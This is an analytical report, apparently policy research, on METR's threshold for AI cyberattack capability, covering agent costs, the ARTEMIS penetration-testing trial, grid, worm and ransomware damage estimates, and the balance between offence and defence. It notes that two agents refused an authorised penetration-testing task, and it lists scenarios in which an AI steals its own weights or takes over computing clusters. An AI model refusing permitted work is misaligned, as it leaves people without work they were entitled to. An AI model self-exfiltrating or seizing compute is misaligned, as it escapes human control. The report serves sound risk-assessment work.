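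Failed attempts can also alert the defenders. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of doing so, and alerted defenders shut the attacker out for good. The probability that the attacker succeeds first is p / (p + 0.05(1 − p)), where p is the success rate per attempt. This is 99% for the expert, 87% for the agent with a 25% success rate, and 45% for the agent with a 4% success rate. Against defenders who notice half of all failures, the expert would still get in 89% of the time, but the better agent would get in only 40% of the time. Repeating attempts cheaply therefore helps most against poorly monitored targets, which are not the kind that states are known for attacking.

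The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An agent might instead succeed every time against a quarter of targets and never against the rest. Its average cost would still be $800 per success, which is fine for a criminal who will take any victim. But a spy who wants one particular company's files would have a 75% chance of failing no matter how much they spent.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

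The most direct comparison of AI agents with professionals on a working network is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025). It tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines that staff and students were using. Everyone had the same job, penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

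The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, themselves. One model plans the work and delegates it to others, as many as eight at a time in the trial, and a separate component checks what they find. The researchers ran a version based on OpenAI's GPT-5 and a more expensive one that combined models from several companies.

Each professional received a flat $2,000 and an account with student-level access, and the researchers asked for at least ten hours of work. ARTEMIS ran for sixteen hours, but only the first ten counted. Each finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity, with a small deduction if the participant confirmed a flaw without showing what an attacker could do with it.

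The expensive version of ARTEMIS came second out of fifteen, behind one professional and ahead of the other nine. The cheap version came seventh. Three entries using existing agents came eleventh, fourteenth and fifteenth. Three more agents found nothing, two because they refused the task.

Lin and colleagues put the cost of "certain ARTEMIS variants" at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, a figure based on the average American penetration tester's salary of about $125,000 a year. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that beat nine professionals cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a person.

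Applying these hourly rates to the ten hours that counted gives a rough cost per valid finding:

| | Place | Valid findings | Cost of ten hours | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 | $600 | $46 |
| ARTEMIS, expensive version | 2nd | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| ARTEMIS, cheap version | 7th | 6 | $182 | $30 |
| Average of the ten professionals | | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |

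Cost per finding is a crude measure, because it counts a trivial flaw as much as a critical one. Using the salary figure for the professionals, the expensive version of ARTEMIS was cheaper by this measure than the average professional but not the best one. Using the $2,000 that participants actually received, the best professional cost $154 per finding and the average one $290, and both versions of ARTEMIS were much cheaper. Whether the agent that came second was cheaper than the person who beat it therefore depends on which human wage is used.

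The agents' costs include only the fees for using the models. They exclude the time of the researcher who watched the agents constantly, ready to stop them, and of the university employee who monitored the network. They also exclude the work of sorting good reports from bad. About a fifth of the expensive version's reports and nearly half of the cheap version's were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports.

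The agents also faced no penalty for being detected, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The test lasted ten hours, while penetration tests usually last one or two weeks, and ten people and two runs of ARTEMIS are too few for a proper statistical comparison. The winner had also studied the network from outside before the timed test began.

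For METR's purposes, the more important difference is between finding flaws and carrying out an attack. The best professionals tended to use a flaw to get further into the network, whereas ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. The study is good evidence that agents built on 2025 models could find flaws in a large, real network for about the price of a professional, but weak evidence about the price of a whole attack when people are trying to stop it. Those models are also now several generations old.

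### The price of human operations

Penetration testers are a convenient comparison because their salaries are published, while those of state hackers are not. Estimates of what state hacking operations cost are very rough. In 2016 Max Smeets wrote in *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?* that "nobody knows", but he explained that costs should fall as attackers make fewer mistakes with practice, specialise, reuse old code and learn from one operation to the next.

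Smeets also described what keeps costs up. Defences improve, and a tool can become useless as soon as somebody fixes the flaw it depends on, so a state needs a steady supply of new tools. It must also hold on to staff who could earn much more in private companies. He quoted a military cyber commander who said the main problem was "people, people, people".

*Oft-Neglected Cost Drivers of Cyber Weapons*, a reply by the Stanford scholar Herb Lin, argues that the true cost is probably higher still. An army can spread the cost of designing a tank over hundreds of identical tanks, but a cyber weapon often works against only one target, and a small change to that target can make it useless. States also pay to gather intelligence on many targets they never attack. To attack an electricity grid, they may need engineers who know the equipment and a test facility to practise in.

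Stuxnet, the operation against Iran's nuclear programme, is the best-studied case, yet even its cost estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred. Ralph Langner, a German researcher who analysed the code, put the development cost at about $10 million, according to Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011). A figure of $1 billion circulated later, but two well-known security experts doubted it, according to a comment on Graham Cluley's blog post *Stuxnet*.

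The Cornell scholar Rebecca Slayton (2017), in *Author's Response to Article Review 83*, estimated that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars, while Iran spent only tens of millions on defence. She called these order-of-magnitude estimates and said she did the analysis largely to show how uncertain such figures are. Intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts, which are part of the cost. These attempts correspond to the failed runs in the formula, so an expert's fee for a successful operation understates the expected cost per success unless it includes the cost of unsuccessful operations.

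Slayton's analysis supports METR's focus on labour in one respect. In a policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she found that most of the cost on both sides went on skilled people rather than technology. But these people included nuclear engineers as well as hackers, and the greatest expense was intelligence. The attackers needed to know how Iran controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, and engineers often pass on that kind of knowledge in person without writing it down, so getting it takes spies on the ground.

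Even if a model had done all the programming for free, the attackers would still have had to pay most of that bill. Langner's estimate of how they spent the development money implies that a model could have saved more. According to Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), he thought that well over half of it went on hiding the attack by making the damage look like ordinary unreliability. An attacker who didn't mind discovery could have skipped much of that work, so a cruder attack with similar physical effects might have cost far less.

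### A threshold that moves by itself

Wages change by a few per cent a year, while the price of AI falls much faster. An ability that costs too much to meet METR's condition one year can therefore meet it the next, even if no model has become better at hacking.

Roodman and Bye measured this decline for the research group Epoch AI in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

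The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, between five- and tenfold a year, for a range of tests that includes software engineering.

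Suppose the hypothetical agent from earlier cost $20,000 a run instead of $200. At a 25% success rate, each success would cost $80,000, or sixteen times the expert's $5,000. The agent would match the expert's cost in about thirteen months if its price fell 13-fold a year, or in about twenty-one months if it fell fivefold a year. Both times are short compared with the years it can take to build strong protection against model theft.

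None of Epoch AI's five tests measures hacking, and prices fell at different rates for different subjects, 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. An intrusion also takes many steps and can fail at any of them, unlike an exam question with one answer. Applying the 13-fold figure to cyberattacks is therefore a guess, but even on the slower estimates, a model that costs ten times as much as human experts would match their price within about eighteen months.

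The price usually falls because a newer and often smaller model reaches the old score, as Luna did. That creates a problem for METR's template, which applies only to models near the frontier. A company might find that its largest model can run damaging attacks at ten times the human price, and correctly conclude that the model is below the threshold. A year later, a small model might run the same attacks for less than a human expert charges. If that model didn't count as a frontier model, the template wouldn't require anyone to test it.

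Other evidence points towards higher costs. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that most automated hacking tools have needed little computation, but the most powerful AI abilities increasingly need a lot. If that continues, the best attacks may remain expensive. CNAS is still concerned, because an attacker can spend the money on one chosen weak point, while a defender may be unable to afford equally good AI for its whole network.

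Both trends can hold at once, as Ben Cottier explained in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Models perform better when more money is spent on running them, so the newest abilities are expensive, but the price of any given level of ability then falls quickly. A new hacking ability is therefore likely to be one that only rich attackers can afford at first, and to match the cost of human experts a year or two later.

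This makes it easier to defend METR's decision to leave the cost condition out of tier 2, the higher tier it added in November 2025. For a model that could run a sophisticated multi-day campaign, the condition would probably give the developer only a short delay.

### Expert pay as a yardstick

States don't choose their operations by comparing hourly wages. Slayton estimated that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at around $10 billion a year, far more than Stuxnet or the defence against it cost, and concluded that leaders were probably not focused on costs. Langner called Stuxnet the most expensive malware in history but a bargain in military terms, since an air strike would have cost several times as much, even without counting casualties. A government that wanted something this badly and couldn't find enough experts would pay three times what they charge for a model to do the work.

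METR could reply that leading states already have the skills, and that the threshold is meant to identify when others get them. That is reasonable for the richest intelligence agencies, but less so for governments with plenty of money and few skilled hackers. Those governments would have the most reason to pay more than human experts cost, so a model could become dangerous in their hands well before its cost fell to that level.

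The same problem arises with criminals, because experts are scarce as well as expensive. A penetration tester's salary reflects how scarce experts are for legal work, but not how hard they are for criminals to hire. A criminal group has to compensate people for the risk of prison, cannot advertise openly, and may hire somebody who talks to the police. It probably has to pay well above the legal wage, and a group without contacts may be unable to hire an expert at any price. If evaluators compare a model's cost with legal salaries, they will judge it to be as cheap as an expert later than a criminal would.

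RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* shows that, until recently, money alone could do little for someone without skills. It describes giving people eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 to solve hacking challenges. The harder challenges were very difficult even for participants with some security background. With newer agents, people without any such expertise can solve them all. An expert's wage was never the relevant comparison for these users, because the agent gave them an ability they had lacked entirely. Solving a challenge is still much easier than attacking a defended network, so this doesn't show that novices can now attack one.

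Cost per success also ignores time. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* points out that agents can be useful even if they are no better than people at a task, as long as they excel in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. An attacker who must act before a flaw is fixed might pay double for a model that finishes in an hour.

These objections all suggest that waiting to require safeguards until AI costs no more than experts' legal wages is too late, at least for some attackers. The cost condition is easiest to defend for a fairly large middle group of criminals who want a profit, can already hire some experts, and would attack more often if they could hire more.

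Even for that group, a developer has to decide whose wages to use before applying the condition. METR doesn't specify a country, or whether the expert is an employee or a contractor, and wages can differ widely. On RAND's scale of attackers, if the maximum budgets had to pay for all the labour, the experienced criminals in OC3 would earn about $200 an hour and the state hackers in OC4 about $50. An agent that cost $59 an hour, as the better version of ARTEMIS does, would be much cheaper than the criminals but slightly too expensive compared with the state hackers. "Comparable" is also vague, since a model that costs twice as much as a human might or might not qualify.

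The choice of tasks may matter even more. Suppose an attack has ten stages, each attempt at a stage costs $100, and the attacker can retry any stage until it works. The expected cost of the attack is the sum of the expected costs of completing each stage. If an agent succeeds in 90% of attempts at each of nine stages and 1% of attempts at the tenth, the nine cost about $1,000 together and the tenth costs $10,000. If its success rate at the tenth stage is 0.1% instead, that stage costs $100,000. The agent's average success rate across the stages is about 81% in both cases, but the second attack costs about nine times as much. A tester who compared prices on a broad set of challenges could find the agent far cheaper than an expert at nearly everything and still not know whether an attack would cost $11,000 or $101,000.

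## What damage is the threshold meant to prevent?

A low price makes attacks more common, but how much that matters depends on the damage each attack does. In April 2025 METR illustrated the threshold with six hypothetical scenarios, and four of them concern attacks on other organisations:

- A worm, meaning a program that copies itself from computer to computer, spreads across critical systems. It carries exploits as powerful as those behind WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms of 2017, and causes $10–100 billion of damage before defenders catch up.
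- An AI attacks several substations of a power grid at once and gets past the safety systems. Major population centres lose power for more than a week, at a cost of at least $10 billion.
- An AI helps criminals run a coordinated ransomware campaign, in which they disable victims' computers and demand money. It picks victims whose stoppage will spread through supply chains, and the combined damage exceeds $10 billion.
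- An AI steals military and commercial secrets. The immediate damage may be under $10 billion, but the theft compromises defence technologies that cost hundreds of billions to develop.

In the remaining two scenarios, an AI steals its own weights or takes over computing clusters. METR did not put a monetary value on the damage from these, because the danger is that copies of a powerful model, or new models trained on the stolen computing power, end up outside anyone's control. In August, METR moved both scenarios to the template's section on automated AI research.

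In August, METR also replaced the sums with "$X billion", for each developer to fill in, probably because nobody agrees on how much damage is too much. Halstead and Righetti (2026) note in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that one American state law uses $1 billion while OpenAI's framework uses $100 billion. The template therefore no longer states how much harm the threshold is meant to prevent. A developer could enter 1 or 100 without changing the definition of the threshold.

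### Worms

NotPetya is the main reason to take the worm scenario seriously. Russia aimed it at Ukraine in June 2017, but it also spread to companies elsewhere and wiped the disks of the computers it reached. Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, came to a halt for a week, according to BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse*.

People often put the total damage at about $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti of GovAI looked for the source of such figures and found only one academic study that explained its method. That study added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. It then compared companies further down the supply chain that depended on those eight with similar companies that didn't, and found that the dependent companies lost another $7.3 billion in revenue.

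The resulting $9.1 billion could be too high, because customers may have bought from a rival or bought later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections were. A rougher calculation, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost $3–10 billion and WannaCry $1–4 billion, and think these may be the two most expensive cyberattacks ever.

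Damage estimates for older worms are much less reliable. At a single US congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

The bottom of METR's range therefore has at least a near precedent, while the top is an extrapolation, though not an absurd one. A researcher found a switch in WannaCry that largely stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think that a worst-case version of either could have cost around $100 billion. They put NotPetya's cost at about $17,000 per infected computer. At that rate, a worm would have to infect about six million computers to do $100 billion of damage, which is fewer than the tens of millions that SoBig infected.

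However, SoBig spread when computers were much easier to infect. NotPetya's cost per computer was also high because it hit large companies, so a worm that mostly reached home computers would do far less damage per machine.

### Power cuts and other physical disruption

No cyberattack has come close to METR's power-grid scenario. These are some of the best-known attacks on infrastructure, with a few recent ones:

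| Attack | Cause | Duration | Known effect or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Intruders switched off substations | Up to about six hours | About 225,000 customers without power |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Malicious software at one substation | Just over an hour | A fifth of the city's power consumption |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Worm that destroyed data | A week at Maersk | $3–10 billion worldwide |
| Triton, 2017 | Malicious software in a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety system | No agreed figure | Plant shut down; no public cost |
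| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Ransomware at an American fuel company | About six days | $4.4 million ransom; total cost unclear |
| Poland, 2025 | Sabotage of wind and solar farms and two heating plants | Short outage at one plant | No loss of heat or power to customers |
| Britain, 2026 | Intrusion at a small generator | Four days | No loss of power to customers |

The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid cut off over 50 substations, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). E-ISAC, through which the American electricity industry shares threat information, still rated the effect on the power system as low because the outage was short and affected only a small share of Ukraine's consumers.

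In GovAI's July 2026 report *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a catastrophic attack, one that does $100 billion of damage, would have to leave around 100 million people without power for about a week. That would be some ten thousand times as disruptive as the worst cyberattack on a grid so far.

A rough check gives the same answer. A hundred million people without power for 168 hours is about 17 billion person-hours. The Ukrainian attack cut off 225,000 customers for six hours at most, which is about 1.4 million customer-hours, some 12,000 times less. METR's $10 billion is a tenth of van der Merwe's sum. If damage rises in proportion to the number of people affected, a week-long blackout would have to hit ten million people to reach METR's figure, and that is still over a thousand times worse than the blackout in Ukraine.

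The dollar estimates of damage are also uncertain. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* reports a scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge in which an attack leaves 93 million Americans without power and causes up to a trillion dollars in economic losses. That upper estimate is ten times van der Merwe's figure for about the same number of people. Lloyd's also expected deaths, which a dollar figure doesn't measure.

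The British attack shows that a long stoppage can be harmless. Hackers whom the press linked to Iran reportedly took the generator offline for four days in July 2026, longer than any of the Ukrainian blackouts. The energy minister called the generator "tiny", and the government has not publicly blamed Iran, according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026).

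A short blackout can be very useful to an attacker. Caracas lost power in January 2026 while American special forces seized Venezuela's president. The Conversation's *Hacking the Grid* describes the episode as a convergence of physical and cyber warfare. A military operation may need the power out for only a few hours, and an outage that short would not count under METR's scenario, which requires a week-long one.

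### Why physical systems are harder to attack

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as substations, pumps and valves. It is usually harder for intruders to reach than an office network, because many companies keep the two apart. It is also harder to do harm once inside. Copying or scrambling files is enough in an office, but an attacker in a power station's control systems still has to know what each device does, how the machinery will respond, and what the safety systems and staff will do next.

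Offices all over the world also run the same few operating systems, so one exploit can work on millions of computers, as NotPetya's did. Two substations may have equipment from different manufacturers and decades, so an exploit that works on one may not work on the other.

The attackers behind the Ukrainian blackout had begun preparing by May 2014, according to CyOTE, about nineteen months before they cut the power for a few hours. AI may shorten that preparation. A security specialist says in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that attackers used to need the actual devices, or long study of their manuals, before they could target them. Other experts in the article think that AI reduces the time and expertise needed.

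Past outages were short mainly because the attackers interrupted the machinery without destroying it. When intruders switch off a substation, engineers can drive there and switch it back on by hand, as they did in Ukraine. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers in Poland tried to wipe the computers of a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. They did stop a turbine at a smaller plant serving 50,000 people, but operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

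To cause a week-long blackout, an attacker would have to either damage equipment that takes a long time to replace or keep the grid down while its operators try to restart it. Van der Merwe examined both and found that no single technical skill would be enough for either. The main obstacle is coordinating many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

Long outages can't be ruled out. The security company Dragos concluded that the Kyiv attackers of 2016 were trying to cause damage lasting weeks or months. Triton targeted the system that shuts a plant down when conditions become dangerous, and disabling it could have led to an explosion. Some states may already be able to do much worse. Van der Merwe thinks that the most capable ones are held back largely by fear of retaliation or escalation. If so, the historical record reflects their restraint as well as the limits of their abilities.

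The obstacles are also smaller where security is poor. In July 2026 hackers targeted over 100 American water systems in at least twelve states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Many of the controllers they attacked were directly reachable from the internet. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that outside contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, so the differences between sites protected utilities less than one might expect.

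Some of these utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, reported notices telling residents to boil their water and long periods of manual operation, but it did not consider any of the disruption significant. That judgement is reasonable on the scale of METR's scenarios. The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended partly on whether a utility could still run its equipment by hand. Utilities that no longer have staff who can do this would presumably suffer longer outages.

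### Ransomware

Criminals can also stop infrastructure without touching operational technology. The ransomware at Colonial Pipeline hit the company's business network, and the company closed the pipeline as a precaution. The $4.4 million ransom understates the harm because it leaves out what customers lost while the pipeline was closed.

Ransomware has also affected whole countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes how a 2022 campaign against Costa Rica's government led it to declare a national emergency. It also cites the International Monetary Fund's 2024 finding that extreme losses from cyber incidents had quadrupled in size since 2017.

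Every element of METR's ransomware scenario therefore has a precedent except the total damage. WannaCry was ransomware, and if it and NotPetya really are the most expensive attacks ever, no ransomware campaign has yet caused $10 billion of damage.

The supply-chain part of the scenario is the most plausible route to such a sum. In the study of NotPetya, companies further down the supply chain lost about four times as much as the companies that the worm hit directly. At that ratio, criminals could cause $10 billion of damage by doing $2 billion of harm to well-chosen victims. But they might not want to. Criminals get their money from the victims and gain nothing when the victims' customers lose money too, while a national crisis brings far more attention from the police and intelligence services. METR's scenario makes most sense for attackers who want the disruption itself, or for criminals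 who think it will force victims to pay faster.

### Stolen secrets

Espionage is the scenario with the clearest precedents and the least useful price tag. Three American cases show why:

- The Office of Personnel Management, whose breach became public in 2015, lost the background-check files of about 21.5 million people. According to Halstead and Righetti, an official review put the cost at $760 million.
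- In the SolarWinds operation, about 18,000 customers installed a software update that Russian intelligence had tampered with. The US government later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had gone on to compromise.
- Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group whose intrusions became public in 2024, got into at least nine American telecommunications companies. It collected records of who had called whom, and listened to some calls of senior political figures.

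The $760 million cost of the personnel breach comes to about $35 per person, but it doesn't include the files' value to Chinese intelligence or the harm from their use. The files contained the debts, foreign contacts and personal problems that people had to disclose to get a security clearance. A foreign service could use them for decades to recognise spies or find people to blackmail. That harm would be very hard to estimate, because the victim may never learn how the thief used the data.

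The harm is also slow and, unlike a blackout, the theft of files can't be reversed. Intruders in all three cases had access for months before anyone expelled them, and they had good reason to avoid visible damage, which would have led to their discovery.

The personnel breach would have fallen short of a $10 billion limit by a factor of thirteen, although many people would consider it more serious than a costlier attack on a retailer. METR seems to have anticipated this problem, since it conceded in April that the immediate damage from its espionage scenario might fall below $10 billion. It then turned to the cost of developing the stolen technology, which isn't a good measure either. If a spy copies the design of a fighter aircraft that cost $200 billion to develop, the owner still has the design and the aircraft. The owner loses military advantage, and how much depends on whether the thief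 can build the aircraft or learn how to defeat it.

METR's espionage scenario has a precedent in China's theft of information about the F-35, an American fighter jet, which Halstead and Righetti list as an example of industrial espionage. They left espionage out of their damage model, along with most political and military harm, because economic losses are easier to quantify and to study without classified information. That is sensible for research, but a company that defined dangerous models by economic losses would overlook much of what state hackers do.

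Theft can also be the first stage of sabotage. According to CERT Polska, the attackers who tried to wipe the computers at the larger Polish heating plant had already spent a long time inside its network and stolen sensitive information about its operations. A company that estimated the cost of such an intrusion before the wiping attempt would have found almost no damage.

### Why the threshold measures ability

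METR wants to prevent these harms, but it defines its threshold by what a model can do, mainly because a developer can test that before releasing the model. The developer can observe the harm only after release, when it may be too late to take the model back.

A developer also can't control most of what determines the harm. In an invented example, five groups in the world can carry out a certain attack, each has a 2% chance of doing so in a given year, and an attack does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of capable groups to 500, the expected harm rises to $10 billion a year. If defenders then learn to cut the damage from each attack by 90%, it falls to $1 billion. The model would get the same test score before and after the defences improved.

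Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of computers. Security has since improved, so a hobbyist with the same skills would achieve much less today, and in recent years only states have carried out major worm attacks.

An ability threshold can therefore be wrong in both directions. It can raise a false alarm over something attackers don't want or can't use. Lukošiūtė gives historical examples of researchers spending a lot of effort on abilities that never became practical threats. The threshold can also trigger too late if a modest ability is enough to get past very weak defences, as might happen at a small water utility.

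METR's August template partly makes up for this. Developers using it combine test results with scenarios and reports of real incidents to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. METR also mentions an alternative from another framework that limits the harm directly, to no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This is much closer to what people care about, but it is difficult to apply. Axios reported that American officials warned in August 2026 that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device involved in the water attacks. If that counts as "enabling" damage, an attack that did little harm may already have broken the limit, perhaps with a model far below METR's threshold.

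Developers usually set a threshold by working backwards from a harm to the ability needed to cause it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they often start from the worst outcomes, including precedents such as NotPetya. This method is hard to apply to METR's scenarios because they lead to different abilities.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of creating a worm, by far, is developing an exploit that works on widely used software without the victim doing anything. WannaCry and NotPetya both appeared within about two months of the leak of the American exploits they used. A model that could only write such exploits would make the worm scenario much more likely, but it wouldn't meet METR's definition because people would still run the attack. METR's worm scenario does use the word "autonomously", but to describe how the worm spreads, and worms have spread on their own without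 AI for decades.

The power-grid scenario depends on coordinating a large operation, so METR's requirement of autonomy suits it much better. But the amount of damage matters here too. Van der Merwe concludes that a grid attack causing $100 billion in damage is a poor trigger for costly safeguards, because an AI that let less skilled attackers manage one would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. He thinks $10 billion attacks look considerably easier and may be more useful for setting thresholds. METR chose $10 billion for its power-grid scenario in April, but later replaced the number with a blank.

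## Would cheap, skilled attacks overwhelm defenders?

METR's third claim is that destructive attacks could become so frequent and large that they overwhelm existing defences. Whether that happens depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how much effort it takes to carry out an attack compared with stopping one. AI reduces both, so a rise in the number of skilled attacks doesn't necessarily mean that more will succeed.

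### Why attackers might gain more

A defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), argues that tools that make finding one cheaper can therefore favour attackers, even if both sides adopt them equally fast.

Suppose a company has 500 systems connected to the internet, and each has a 0.5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker could find and use. The chance that at least one system has such a flaw is 92%. If the company uses AI to remove nine in ten of these flaws, the chance is still 22%. Criminals who don't care which company they attack can then move on to one that did less.

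Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack would cost $5,000 to $10,000 in computing with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, and could cost as little as $50 to $100 with the cheapest models. But these are costs per attempt. Mythos was the first model to complete a long simulated attack in British government tests, so a much cheaper model may never complete one, and the expected cost per success could be far higher.

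Attackers can also automate more freely, according to Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose argument appears in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An exploit either works or it doesn't, which gives an AI agent a clear signal to learn from. Defensive work often has no such signal, and a mistake can do serious damage because defenders are changing systems in use. A badly chosen firewall rule, for example, can halt a business just as an attack can. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

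If he is right, full automation would move the shortage of skilled labour from attackers to defenders. An attacker could run a hundred copies of a model in parallel, while the target company's few security staff would still have to approve each response. CNAS adds that attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less when their AI makes mistakes.

### Why defenders might gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic initially released Mythos only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, to give them a head start. The partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

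Repairs have accelerated. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the Mythos announcement, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a November 2026 speech covered in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The British government tested frontier models on its own networks in Project DROMOS. It planned a four-week pilot, then extended the project to live systems, where the models found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

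These figures are good evidence that defenders are using AI on a large scale, but weaker evidence that they are winning, because the figures count repairs rather than attacks prevented. A project that has fixed a thousand flaws could have almost none left, or thousands.

Defenders also know their own systems. The NCSC expects the "structural advantage" to remain with them because they run the environment, can monitor and change it, and can define what normal behaviour looks like. An intruder has to learn how the environment works from inside, without attracting attention. The agency adds that defenders will benefit from this advantage only with investment and discipline.

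Finally, attackers who strike more often are easier to notice. If each attack has a 1% chance of exposing a group's methods, a group that attacks ten times a year has about a 10% chance of exposure that year, and one that attacks 500 times is almost certain to be exposed. Other potential victims can then block those methods. This protection would be weaker if a model could vary its methods between victims, and it doesn't help organisations that ignore warnings.

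### Nine risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to put numbers on these effects. For each of nine kinds of attack, they estimated the yearly damage by multiplying four factors:

damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers assumed that, without AI, ten criminal groups would each attack 200 companies a year, succeed 6.4% of the time, and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to 128 successful attacks and about $102 million of damage a year.

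To estimate the probability of success, they divided each attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and multiplied the chances of completing each step. Small improvements at each step therefore compound. If an attack has nine steps and each works 74% of the time, the whole attack works about 7% of the time. If AI raised each step to 80%, the whole attack would work about 13% of the time.

The researchers then asked security experts how AI would change each factor. They approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part. A typical question was how likely a group would be to complete a certain step with an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. The problems came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people to report. The experts answered, discussed their reasons, and answered again.

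This took eight weeks and cost $10,000 for the small-company model alone, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an online summary of the project. For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The table uses RAND's categories of attacker to show how the estimated risk changed with the best AI of late 2025.

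| Attacker | Attack | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Invoice fraud against smaller companies | Up, by the most |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion | Up |
| OC2 | Theft and sale of login details | Up |
| OC3 | Floods of traffic that knock services offline | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small companies | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large companies | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company | Up |
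| OC4 | Sabotage of a large electricity company | Up |
| OC5 | Espionage against an arms manufacturer | Down |

The two decreases are probably not real. The simulated experts' uncertainty ranges were narrower than those in the estimates without AI, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this lowered the averages. The simulated experts did, however, suggest that AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down.

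The results show no clear pattern by skill, and no single factor explains most of the increase. The number of attacks per group was never the main factor. This counts somewhat against METR's argument, which relies heavily on attacks becoming more frequent, although having more attackers would also make attacks more frequent.

For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' most likely values were as follows, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets:

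| | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Total damage per year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

The $1 million gap between the $102 million and $103 million figures does not measure how much damage the AI of 2025 added, because the first is a product of best guesses and the second is the most likely value of a very lopsided distribution with a much higher average. Comparing the two AI columns is safer, and the most likely damage roughly doubles between them.

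The human experts broadly agreed with the simulated ones about probabilities, but their estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times higher. Some thought that the hardest part of joining the ransomware business isn't technical. LockBit, a well-known ransomware group, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims are more likely to take a threat seriously if it comes from a name they recognise. Others doubted that groups would want to attack much more often, since that could attract attention.

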